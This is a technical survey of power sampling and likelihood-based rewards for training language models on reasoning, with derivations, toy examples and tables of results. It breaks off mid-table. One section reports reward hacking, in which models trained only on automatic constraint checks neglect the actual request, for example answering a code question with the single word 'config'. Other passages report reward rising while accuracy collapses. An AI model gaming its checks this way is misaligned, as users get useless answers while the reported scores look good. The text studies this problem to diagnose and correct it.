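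### Many routes to the same answer

The distractor problem also arises with lines of reasoning. A maths question usually has one correct answer but many correct ways to reach it, and the power distribution sharpens each route separately. Wang and colleagues give an example in which three routes lead to answer *a*, each with a probability of 0.2, and one route leads to answer *b* with a probability of 0.4. The total probability is therefore 0.6 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*. With α at 2, the three routes to *a* have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and the single route to *b* has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so *b* becomes the more probable answer.

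To fix this, they add up the probability of each answer over many sampled routes and sharpen the totals. Squaring the totals in the example gives 0.36 for *a* and 0.16 for *b*. They tested different combinations with Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 candidates.

| What they sharpened | Expected accuracy | Coverage |
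|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.5% | 82.8% |
| Reasoning only (exponent 1.005) | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| Answers only (exponent 4) | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| Both | 74.6% | 78.3% |

Sharpening only the answers worked best. Sharpening the reasoning improved the typical candidate but left more problems with no correct candidate. Agreement between reasoning paths was therefore a better guide than the likelihood of any single path.

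The sampler, not the power distribution, causes some of this loss of variety. Power-SMC grows many partial answers in parallel, periodically deleting those with low weights and copying those with high weights. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* that a partial answer with a low weight can still turn out to be right once finished. A gentler rule for deleting and copying increased coverage in 13 of their 15 combinations of model and test. Karan and Du's sampler, which never copies answers, also preserved variety well. With many attempts per problem, it solved about as many MATH500 problems as ordinary sampling, while the reinforcement-trained model solved fewer.

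### Whether short answers gain

All these methods sharpen using the full sequence log-likelihood, without correcting for length. Theodoropoulos and colleagues show how this can favor short outputs, using a model that has a 50% chance of stopping at each step and a limit of two tokens. The shortest output has a probability of 1/2, and the two longer ones have 1/4 each. Sharpening with α = 2 raises the probability of the shortest output to 2/3 and lowers the others to 1/6 each.

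Karan and Du's sampler adds its own bias towards short answers. Once a revision shortens an answer, later revisions regenerate text only up to the new length, so the answer can never grow back. A correct Metropolis–Hastings rule would reject moves that can't be reversed. Theodoropoulos and colleagues fixed this by letting every revision run to the same maximum length, filling the space after the end of an answer with padding that doesn't lower its likelihood. This removes the sampler's bias, but the power distribution itself is still biased towards short outputs.

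| Method | Length of answers | Treatment of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | Free, up to 3,072 tokens | Favoured, and the sampler cannot lengthen them again |
| Xiao and colleagues | Free, up to 3,072 tokens | Favoured, with the same kind of sampler |
| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 3,072 or 6,144 tokens | The formulas compare only texts of equal length |
| Theodoropoulos and colleagues | Free, up to a limit for each test | Favoured, but the sampler can lengthen them again |
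| Wang and colleagues | Free, up to 4,224–16,384 tokens | Short reasoning favoured slightly, as the exponents are close to 1 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Free | Finished answers keep their weight while others continue to lose it |

In practice, the answers did not get shorter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH500 averaged 600 tokens with ordinary sampling, 679 with power sampling and 671 after reinforcement learning. This is probably because each extra token lowers the log-likelihood very little in this kind of text. Xiao and colleagues measured an average log-likelihood of −0.033 per token under power sampling, which corresponds to a probability of about 97%. At that average, 79 more tokens lower an answer's log-likelihood by only about 2.6, and a single doubtful step can lower it by more.

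Length limits can distort the comparisons in another way. Wang and colleagues' method cuts off long reasoning to leave room for a final answer, but the ordinary sampling they compare it with does not. With Qwen3-8B on AIME, ordinary sampling scored 55.6%, and their method with all sharpening switched off scored 67.8%. More than half of the method's 21.7-point gain therefore did not come from sharpening.

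### What sharpening cannot add

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, using the model's own log-likelihood for a response as a "self-reward". A fully sharpened model puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest self-reward. The power distribution is only partly sharpened. Setting the reward to log p(y) in the formula for the optimal policy gives a distribution proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so an exponent of 4 corresponds to a KL penalty of β = 1/3.

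The theory starts from the objection that a model can't create information it does not already have. Sharpening never changes which of two outputs is more probable, and it leaves impossible outputs impossible. If a model gives a false answer a higher probability than the true one, sharpening makes the error more frequent. But it can save computation. A model may give a good proof a higher probability than any bad one and still rarely produce it, because the proof requires many small choices to be correct.

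How hard it is to find the best response depends on coverage, which in this theory means the probability that the original model gives to its own highest-scoring response. (Wang and colleagues define coverage in terms of correct answers instead.) If that probability is 1%, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the response at least once. If it is one in a million, the same chance requires about three million samples. For an open-ended request where even the most probable response has a probability of 10^−30, sampling would in practice never find it, though that response may not be worth finding.

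### When likelihood tracks correctness

The results are strongest for questions with one checkable answer. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also direct revisions to positions where the model is uncertain, but they caution that uncertainty in open-ended writing often reflects freedom of style rather than a decision that could go wrong. They tested only reasoning tasks and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Karan and Du tested general requests using AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model compares each response with a fixed alternative. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.1% to 8.6%, slightly above the 7.6% of the reinforcement-trained version. For Phi-3.5-mini, however, simply lowering the temperature did better than power sampling.

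Confidence also has to match correctness among answers to the same question. Guo and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to have more total uncertainty than correct ones, but they pooled answers to different questions. Easy questions produce answers that are both confident and correct, so this pattern could appear even if likelihood were useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Xiao and colleagues' formula compares answers to a single question, as sharpening requires. They found that the relationship holds for many maths questions and fails for some.

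Finally, the pressure toward more probable answers has to be moderate. In the earlier toy model, the power distribution raises the probability of the empty output from 0.1% to 0.4% when α is 2, 6% when α is 4, and 95% when α is 8. With more good texts, the empty output would dominate at a lower α.

Karan and Du's sampler would probably hide such a problem, much as a narrow beam does. Suppose an empty answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the most probable first token has 10%. At a temperature of 1/4, the sampler's chance of proposing the empty answer from the first position is less than one in a trillion, even if that answer is the most probable one under the power distribution.

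## Rewarding a model for the likelihood of its own output

Power sampling applies a fixed amount of sharpening without changing the model, whereas a self-likelihood reward trains the sharpening into the model. The model receives a higher reward for a more probable answer, and training then makes similar answers even more probable. Developers can run this training on any set of questions because they don't need to supply correct answers. The amount of sharpening depends on the KL penalty and on whether the likelihood comes from the frozen reference model or the model in training.

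### Deriving the optimum

Both derivations below start from the objective given earlier, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the trained model q from the reference model p. The weight on the log-likelihood is λ.

If the reference model supplies the likelihood, the reward is λ log p(y). Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

```
q*(y)  =  p(y) · exp( (λ/β) · log p(y) ) / Z  =  p(y)^(1 + λ/β) / Z
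```

This is again the power distribution, with an exponent of 1 + λ/β instead of 1 + 1/β. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the case λ = 1 for outputs of a fixed length.

If the model in training supplies the likelihood, the reward is λ log q(y), which changes as the model changes. The formula for the optimal policy assumes a fixed reward, so the derivation has to go back to the objective:

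```
average of  λ log q(y) − β log( q(y) / p(y) )   over outputs y from q
   =  average of  β log p(y) − (β − λ) log q(y)
   =  (β − λ) · [ log Z − KL( q ‖ p^α / Z ) ]      where α = β / (β − λ)
```

The last line holds when λ is smaller than β. The optimal q is then the power distribution with exponent β/(β − λ), which makes the KL divergence zero. When λ equals β, the log q(y) term disappears, and the model maximises what remains by always writing the reference model's mode. When λ is larger than β, the log q(y) term changes sign and rewards certainty. Always writing the mode maximises both terms, so it remains the optimum.

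Using the model's own likelihood as the reward sharpens the model more, because the reward grows with the model's confidence. Suppose training runs to the optimum with the reward held fixed, then recomputes the reward from the new model and repeats. If λ is half of β, the exponent goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, and 1.875, approaching 2. If λ equals β, the exponent goes from 1 to 2, 3, and 4, and keeps growing without limit.

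In the toy model, which has one empty output and 4,092 good texts, the two rewards give these results:

| λ divided by β | Exponent, reference model's likelihood | Empty outputs | Exponent, trained model's own likelihood | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.3% | 4 | 6% |
| 0.875 | 1.875 | 0.3% | 8 | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4% | no limit | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 6% | no limit | 100% |
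| 7 | 8 | 95% | no limit | 100% |

A developer can choose the exponent fairly easily when the reward uses the reference model's likelihood. This is harder when the reward uses the trained model's own likelihood, because raising λ from just 0.5β to 0.875β moves the result from mild sharpening to near-total collapse.

Training algorithms usually treat the reward as fixed during each update, whereas the second derivation lets it vary with q. This makes no difference on average, because the extra term in the gradient is the average gradient of log q(y), which is zero since the probabilities add up to one. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) uses the same fact to derive a training objective for the power distribution.

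Some developers leave out the KL penalty, which sets β to zero. If the reward is the reference model's likelihood, the optimal model then always writes the reference model's most likely output. If the reward is the trained model's own likelihood, any model that always writes the same output is optimal. In that case, we can predict from the derivation that variety will disappear, but not which output the model will settle on.

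Rewarding the average log-likelihood instead favours the 200-token repetition that averaging ranked first in the toy model. If the reward is λ times the reference model's average log-likelihood, the repetition makes up half of the optimal policy's outputs when λ is about 34 times β. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.001 give a ratio of 1,000, well above that.

### Why training may never get there

The optimum is defined over all possible outputs, but the model learns only from those it samples. GRPO, for example, samples a group of outputs for each prompt, often eight. It computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. An output that never appears in a group is never reinforced,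 however high its reward would have been. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about one in 1,250 groups of eight.

Training can also settle on a single good text first. Suppose that noise in an update makes one good text in the toy model slightly more probable than the others. With a reward based on the model's own likelihood, that text then gets a slightly higher reward, which makes it more probable still. Eventually all eight outputs in a group are copies of it. Their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and training stops.

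This protection is weaker in a real model. Prompts share parameters, so an update on one prompt affects the others. Eight samples for each of 17,000 prompts make 136,000 outputs, of which about 14 would be empty at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Training can also reach very short outputs gradually, even if no empty ones are sampled at the start. Slightly shorter answers are common, and once training makes them typical, even shorter ones start to appear.

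### Rewarding the reference model's likelihood

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used the reference model's log-likelihood as the only reward, with no KL penalty. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on maths problems for 500 or 1,000 updates. With Qwen3-4B, the reward rose throughout training while the answers kept getting shorter. Accuracy on new problems improved at first and then fell sharply. The rise in reward shows that the optimisation was working, so a better training algorithm would not have prevented the fall in accuracy.

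Mittal and colleagues tested whether length was responsible by having the model always write up to the length limit, continuing past the end-of-sequence token. The reward covered all of the tokens, so the model could not increase its reward by stopping early. They still measured accuracy using only the text before the first end-of-sequence token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

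| Reward | Length in training | MATH500, stopped early | MATH500, end of training | Minerva, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-likelihood | Free | 63.5 | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| Reference log-likelihood | Fixed | 63.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Correct final answer | Free | 66.8 | 66.9 | 27.2 |
| Correct final answer | Fixed | 65.8 | 65.8 | 26.7 |

Between the early stop and the end of training, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 44 points with free length and by 3 with fixed length. Most of the collapse therefore came from summing log-probabilities, which favors short answers. Fixing the length is not a practical remedy, because it trains the model on text after the answer that nobody will read. Even with fixed length, rewarding likelihood did worse than rewarding correct answers.

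Mittal and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution, which corresponds to a limited exponent in the first derivation. When answer length was unconstrained, these runs also became unstable at higher exponents. Karan and Du's sampler had targeted the same kind of distribution, and its answers did not get shorter. Mittal and colleagues conclude that samplers do well partly because they have too little computation to reach the optimum.

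Training a model on the sampler's outputs seems to keep this benefit. Tomihari and Sato used Karan and Du's sampler, with an exponent of 4, to write answers to 500 maths problems, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate them. With ordinary sampling, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. At a temperature of 0.25 it reached 72.2%, about the same as the original model with power sampling (71.4%), and used much less computation. The training examples came from the original model and stayed fixed, so there was no loop in which a more confident model earned larger rewards.

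As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a network with random parameters. The average log-likelihood of its outputs rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but none of its answers were correct with or without power sampling, which shows that likelihood can rise with no gain in accuracy.

### Five rewards without correct answers

In March 2026, He and colleagues, who also ran the study of unsupervised reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. By default, they used no KL penalty.

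| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Average log-likelihood | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |
| Token entropy | Little uncertainty about the next token, on average | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average | Slow decline |
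| Majority vote | The same final answer as most of the group | Slow decline |

Strictly, only the probability product and the average log-likelihood (which He et al. call "trajectory-level entropy") reward a model for the likelihood of its own output. Token entropy and self-certainty measure how confident the model is at each step, regardless of which token it then chooses.

All five rewards improved accuracy at first. Training with the majority-vote reward did as well as training with correct answers for a while, but then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When He and colleagues combined all the settings that had made training more stable, the run still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

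Like the reference log-likelihood in Mittal and colleagues' experiment, the probability product fails by favouring short answers. He and colleagues suggest that correcting for length would probably reduce this problem. But average log-likelihood already corrects for length, and using it as the reward led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, as one would expect from the toy model's ranking.

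Training pushes the model toward short or repetitive outputs because of the answers it happens to sample along the way. Among eight ordinary answers, the shortest tends to have the highest probability and the most repetitive tends to have the highest average per token, so training reinforces those. The optimum alone doesn't explain either failure, because without a KL penalty, a model that always writes the same long and correct solution would also earn the maximum under both rewards.

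A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse under majority voting by only about 40 updates and did little for the two self-likelihood rewards. He et al. explain that a penalty designed for fixed rewards cannot stabilise rewards that change with the model. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably makes this worse. If the average log-likelihoods in a group typically differ by 0.02, dividing by 0.02 multiplies the weight λ by 50. As the model's outputs become more alike, the differences shrink and the multiplier grows, so λ's effective weight can overtake β even if it starts out small.

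### Strengthening what the model already prefers

The early gains could mean that the model learns to correct its mistakes, or only that it becomes more consistent. To find out which, He and colleagues picked 25 problems from MATH500 at random and trained a separate copy of the model on each one, with average log-likelihood as the reward. Each run lasted 100 updates, with eight samples per update. Throughout training, they checked whether greedy decoding gave the correct answer.

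For 22 of the 25 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. For the other three, the preference changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two problems that improved, the model already gave correct solutions a higher average log-likelihood than wrong ones, even though greedy decoding did not produce a correct solution.

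Training on one problem can nevertheless help with another. He and colleagues chose six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, yet it began to solve two problems it had not trained on, the same two that had changed from wrong to right earlier. Training had made the model more confident in general, which helped wherever it already favored the right answer. This may explain why accuracy can rise early in training even when many of the rewarded answers are wrong.

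The number of training problems also affects stability. In runs of 600 updates with the majority-vote reward, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems improved test results even when He and colleagues deliberately chose problems with a wrong majority answer.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this through the parameters that problems share. Training updates a parameter that affects every problem, such as one that biases the model towards short answers or a particular number, on each problem it sees, but updates a parameter that affects a single problem only when that problem comes up, which happens less often in a larger training set. With many problems, a shared bias can therefore become dominant before the model has settled on an answer to each one. In the extreme case, the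 model gives the same answer to everything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that answering "0" to every maths problem would receive full reward under majority voting.

Ding tested the explanation in simulations and in a small Transformer, where removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. These experiments used majority votes instead of likelihood, but stopping early and repeating a phrase are behaviors that work on almost any prompt, so a likelihood reward should be able to spread them in the same way.

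How long a model takes to collapse can help a developer choose which model to train, and measuring it takes only a short run that needs no correct answers. He et al. trained seven models with the majority-vote reward, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

### Adding likelihood to another reward

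Likelihood can also supplement a reward that measures something else. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (October 2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tried this on requests that come with a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program can check the constraint but not whether the response answers the request. When that check is the only reward, models learn to neglect the answer. For example, after this training, one model responded only "config" when asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times.

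Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what this reward leaves out. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

```
log p(y | x, c)  =  log p(c | x, y)  +  log p(y | x)  −  log p(c | x)
```

The program's check stands in for the first term on the right. The last term is the same for every response. The reward omits the middle term, the likelihood of the response given the request alone. A response such as "config" satisfies the constraint but would be a very improbable reply to the request alone.

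The obvious remedy is to add this likelihood to the reward as a bonus. Yoon and colleagues computed each response's average log-likelihood under the frozen reference model, given only the request, and took the exponential to get a probability. The ordinary reward was the share of constraints the response met. If it met at least one, they added 0.1 times this probability.

The bonus replaced very short responses with very long ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average length rose from 485 tokens before training to 1,677, close to the limit of 2,048. Quality, which another language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses were full of repeated phrases, and the share of two-token sequences in a response that were distinct fell from 71% to 18%.

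The bonus had this effect even though it was tiny compared with the reward of 1 for meeting every constraint. As the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, the bonus rose from roughly 0.02 to 0.05. GRPO is again a likely explanation. When all eight responses to a prompt meet its constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages of the usual size.

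### Keeping likelihood within a range

Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), tries to keep likelihood in a normal range rather than maximise it. Before training, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraint and one without it. The method then computes the average log-likelihood of each response given the request alone. The response written with the constraint sets the lower bound of the range, and the response written without it sets the upper bound.

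The reward depends on where a new response falls:

- **Below the lower bound,** it gets the ordinary reward for meeting constraints and no bonus.
- **Between the bounds,** it gets the ordinary reward plus a fixed bonus of 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- **Above the upper bound,** it gets nothing, even if it meets every constraint.

Suppose the bounds for a prompt with one constraint are −1.5 and −0.9. With these invented numbers, four responses would receive the following rewards:

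| Response | Average log-likelihood | Constraint met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | −5.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Full answer | −1.2 | Yes | 1.1 |
| Full answer | −1.2 | No | 0 |
| Repeated phrase | −0.3 | Yes | 0 |

The upper bound is the likelihood of an ordinary sample from the reference model, not of its mode. Responses that are much easier to predict than an ordinary reply are suspicious, and the method treats them that way. (Sometimes the lower bound turns out to be higher than the upper one. The method then gives no bonus and only withholds the reward above the upper bound.)

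The results for Qwen3-1.7B include versions of CALIF with one of the bounds removed:

| Training reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
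| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, a one-word response gets the same bonus as a full answer, so the model ends up much as it did with the constraint reward alone. Without the upper bound, responses become longer and more predictable, and quality falls by half a point, compared with two points under the direct bonus. The direct bonus keeps growing with likelihood, while CALIF's stops growing once a response passes the lower bound. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing the incentive to increase likelihood further.

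With CALIF, the share of constraints met falls from 41.4% to 28.8%, which gives up part of the gain from training. A stronger KL penalty gives up much more. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.05 with the constraint reward, quality recovered to 3.98, but the model met only 23.0% of the constraints, hardly more than before training. CALIF also preserved quality without a KL penalty.

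The pattern held across five model settings with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on constraints alone lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96, while CALIF kept it at 4.59. CALIF depends on a reference model that already answers the request well without the constraint, because that model's responses define the normal range. If the reference model can't handle a request, the range would be that of typical bad answers.

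### Length changes that come from the loss

A model's responses can also change in length for a reason unrelated to the reward. The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) by the number of tokens in that response, which has the same effect as dividing the response's advantage by its length.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that length plays no part in it. The table shows the push on each token for responses with an advantage of 1 or −1:

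| Response | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, advantage 1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, advantage −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Training reinforces each token of the short correct answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long correct one, and discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long wrong one. Correct answers therefore tend to get shorter and wrong ones longer. Developers can avoid this by dividing every response's total loss by the same number, such as a fixed constant or the total number of tokens in the batch.

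GRPO's division by length can make responses grow during training, so it is worth ruling out before attributing the growth to the reward. It can't account for the main results above. Yoon and colleagues used GRPO throughout, but responses shrank to 152 tokens with the constraint reward and grew to 1,677 with the likelihood bonus. In He and colleagues' experiments, also with GRPO, answers became too short under the probability product and repetitive under the average. Mittal and colleagues used a different algorithm and largely prevented the collapse by removing the reward for stopping early. The division by length may still have affected the size of some of these changes.

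## Rewarding a model for the likelihood of a known answer

Many training sets supply an answer to each question, and a known-answer likelihood reward uses that answer to judge the model's reasoning. After the model writes out its reasoning, the training program inserts the known answer in place of the model's own and computes the probability the model assigns to it, given the question and the reasoning. Reasoning that makes the known answer more probable earns a higher reward.

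A model rewarded for the likelihood of its own output can score well by writing something short or repetitive. It can't do this when the reward is the likelihood of a known answer, because the scored text is fixed. The answer also comes from outside the model, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

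The method is attractive for subjects such as law or chemistry, where a program often can't tell whether an answer is right. It also takes little compute, because the model only has to process the known answer once. In *NOVER* (2025), one of several such systems, computing the scores took about 5% of the training time.

### Where length cancels and where it returns

Training usually compares each piece of reasoning, or trace, with others for the same question. If the known answer's length or odd formatting lowers its log-likelihood by 5 whatever the reasoning, every trace's score and the group's average both fall by 5, so the differences between them stay the same.

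Questions with long answers can still produce larger updates, because a log-likelihood summed over 200 tokens usually varies more from trace to trace than one summed over two. Dividing the sum by the answer's length reduces this difference. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLPR* that dividing by length has no effect if the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

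Training can also change the length of the reasoning. The reasoning tokens are not part of the score, so training favours whatever length makes the known answer most probable.

### Five versions of the reward

Let p1 to pn be the probabilities of the known answer's n tokens, each given the question, the trace and the earlier tokens of the answer. Their product, P, is the probability of the whole answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which uses P as the reward. RLPR uses the mean of the token probabilities. JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), scores a group of G traces together.

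| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | P = p1 · p2 · ... · pn |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p1 + p2 + ... + pn) / n |
| Log-likelihood | log P = log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pn |
| Average log-likelihood | (log P) / n |
| Group estimate (JEPO) | log( (P1 + P2 + ... + PG) / G ) |

Suppose a model writes a better and a worse trace for each of two questions. The first question's answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 after the better trace and 0.4 after the worse one. The second question's answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.33 after the better trace and 0.28 after the worse one.

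| Reward | Short answer, better trace | Short answer, worse trace | Long answer, better trace | Long answer, worse trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.64 | 0.16 | 5 × 10^−97 | 3 × 10^−111 |
| Mean token probability | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.45 | −1.83 | −221.7 | −254.6 |
| Average log-likelihood | −0.22 | −0.92 | −1.11 | −1.27 |
| Group estimate | −0.92 for the pair | | −222.4 for the pair | |

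For the long answer, the probability rewards for the two traces are so close to zero that the difference between them can't change the model, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round both to zero. The log-likelihood preserves the difference, but the gap between the traces is 24 times as large for the long answer as for the short one. With the average log-likelihood, the gap is larger for the short answer.

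JEPO's objective is the log of the answer's average probability over all the traces the model might write. Averaging the separate log-likelihoods underestimates this objective. For the short answer, that average is −1.14, while the log of the average probability is −0.92. JEPO credits each trace with the group's estimate minus the same estimate without that trace. The better trace for the short answer gets +0.92 and the worse one −0.47. For the long answer, the credits are +32.2 and −0.69, before JEPO rescales and clips them. The penalty for a trace is at most log(G/(G − 1)), where G is the group size. This limit is 0.29 for a group of four, so a failed attempt is penalized only slightly when another attempt succeeds.

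Dividing by length therefore changes more than the scale of JEPO's credits. If the program divided each log-likelihood by 200 before averaging, the credits for the long answer would be +0.09 and −0.08, and JEPO would no longer emphasize the best trace. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO did not work well on mathematical proofs with this division.

### Probabilities as rewards for short answers

The probability reward has a simple justification when an answer has only one correct form. Suppose the known answer has a probability of 0.64 after a given trace. If the model sampled an answer and received a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, its average reward would be 0.64. VeriFree uses 0.64 directly as the reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected update unchanged and never makes the updates noisier.

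They trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only those with answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that also covers many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 59.8% to 67.2%. It reached 65.9% when trained with a separate model that judged the answers. The two smaller models scored within about half a point of the same models trained with a judge. Responses became longer at all three sizes, increasing from 613 to 776 tokens for the largest model.

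Zhou and colleagues also object that a log-likelihood reward could teach a model to ignore its own reasoning. Each of these methods can train the model both to make good traces more probable and to make the known answer more probable after a given trace. VeriFree weights the second part by P, so that part has little effect after a bad trace. A log-likelihood reward gives it full weight after every trace. If the model reasons that there are 7 apples and the known answer is 6, training still pushes it to write 6.

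Tang and colleagues' results support this concern for short answers only. On the competition problems in MATH, JEPO worked best when the second part had a weight of 0.01 or less. On proofs, it needed a weight of about 1. Without the second part, the model's predictions of unseen proofs plateaued at a worse level. Tang and colleagues suggest that a trace for a proof is often only an outline, so the model still has to learn how to write the proof from it.

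### Why RLPR averages probabilities

A single improbable token can dominate the product of an answer's token probabilities. In an example from RLPR, the tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product is five times as high after the second trace, although the difference may only reflect a synonym. The mean is nearly the same, at 0.54 after the first trace and 0.55 after the second.

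Yu and colleagues tested this reward against human marks for eight responses to each of 50 maths questions and 50 general questions. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a reward ranks a correct response above a wrong one. On the general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a model trained to judge answers scored 0.69. The mean token probability scored about 0.90, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals. On maths, the rule-based checker scored 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

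Training with RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, from 41.4% to 55.4%. When the reward was the sequence likelihood instead of the mean token probability, the score fell from 41.4% to 33.5%. RLPR's training set included answers that VeriFree would have excluded as too long. Yu and colleagues also trained the same model with VeriFree, and it scored 47.6%, so a product of probabilities can work as a reward when the answers are short enough.

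RLPR also subtracts the score that the known answer gets with no reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtracted score is the same for every trace in a group, so subtracting it does not change how the traces compare. Any effect on the comparison must come from setting negative results to zero, which gives the same reward to all reasoning that lowers the answer's score. Leaving out both steps lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points.

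Averaging token probabilities makes the reward less sensitive to a single important token. If a 50-token answer depends on one name, and the probability of that name falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the mean probability falls by only 0.018, while the log-likelihood falls by 6.8. A reward that barely penalizes synonyms will also barely penalize some real mistakes, although GRPO's rescaling can enlarge small differences when the rest of the answer is equally probable after every trace.

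### A comparison on short answers

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards under matched conditions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama 3.2 family and one from Qwen2.5. Two of their datasets had short answers that a program could check (MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000). The other two had about 50,000 long answers each. Alpaca contains replies to general instructions, and NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs.

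The table gives results for Qwen on MATH. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood of the known answers, so lower is better. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the known answer without reasoning first.

| Training | Correct, greedy decoding (%) | Correct, sampling (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 |
| Exact match, 1 or 0 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
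| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 |
| Log-likelihood | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |
| Average log-likelihood | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 |

All five rewards gave nearly the same accuracy with greedy decoding, but with ordinary sampling the log-likelihood rewards did more than ten points worse than exact match. The log-likelihood rewards and the mean token probability reward gave by far the best perplexity.

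The logarithm explains this pattern. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.01 to the probability reward but 9.2 to the log-likelihood, so a log-likelihood reward teaches the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer. Sampling sometimes picks one of the less likely answers, while greedy decoding ignores them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this is why Tang and colleagues, who sampled their answers, found the plain log-likelihood weaker than JEPO on MATH. In their own runs with groups of four, JEPO beat the plain log-likelihood by 3.5 to 6.2 points under sampling in all four combinations of model and dataset, but showed no consistent advantage under greedy decoding.

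### Long answers and disappearing reasoning

On long answers, rewarding log-likelihood only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the model almost stopped reasoning. These are the results for Llama on NuminaProof:

| Training | Average log-likelihood of known proofs | Reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 |
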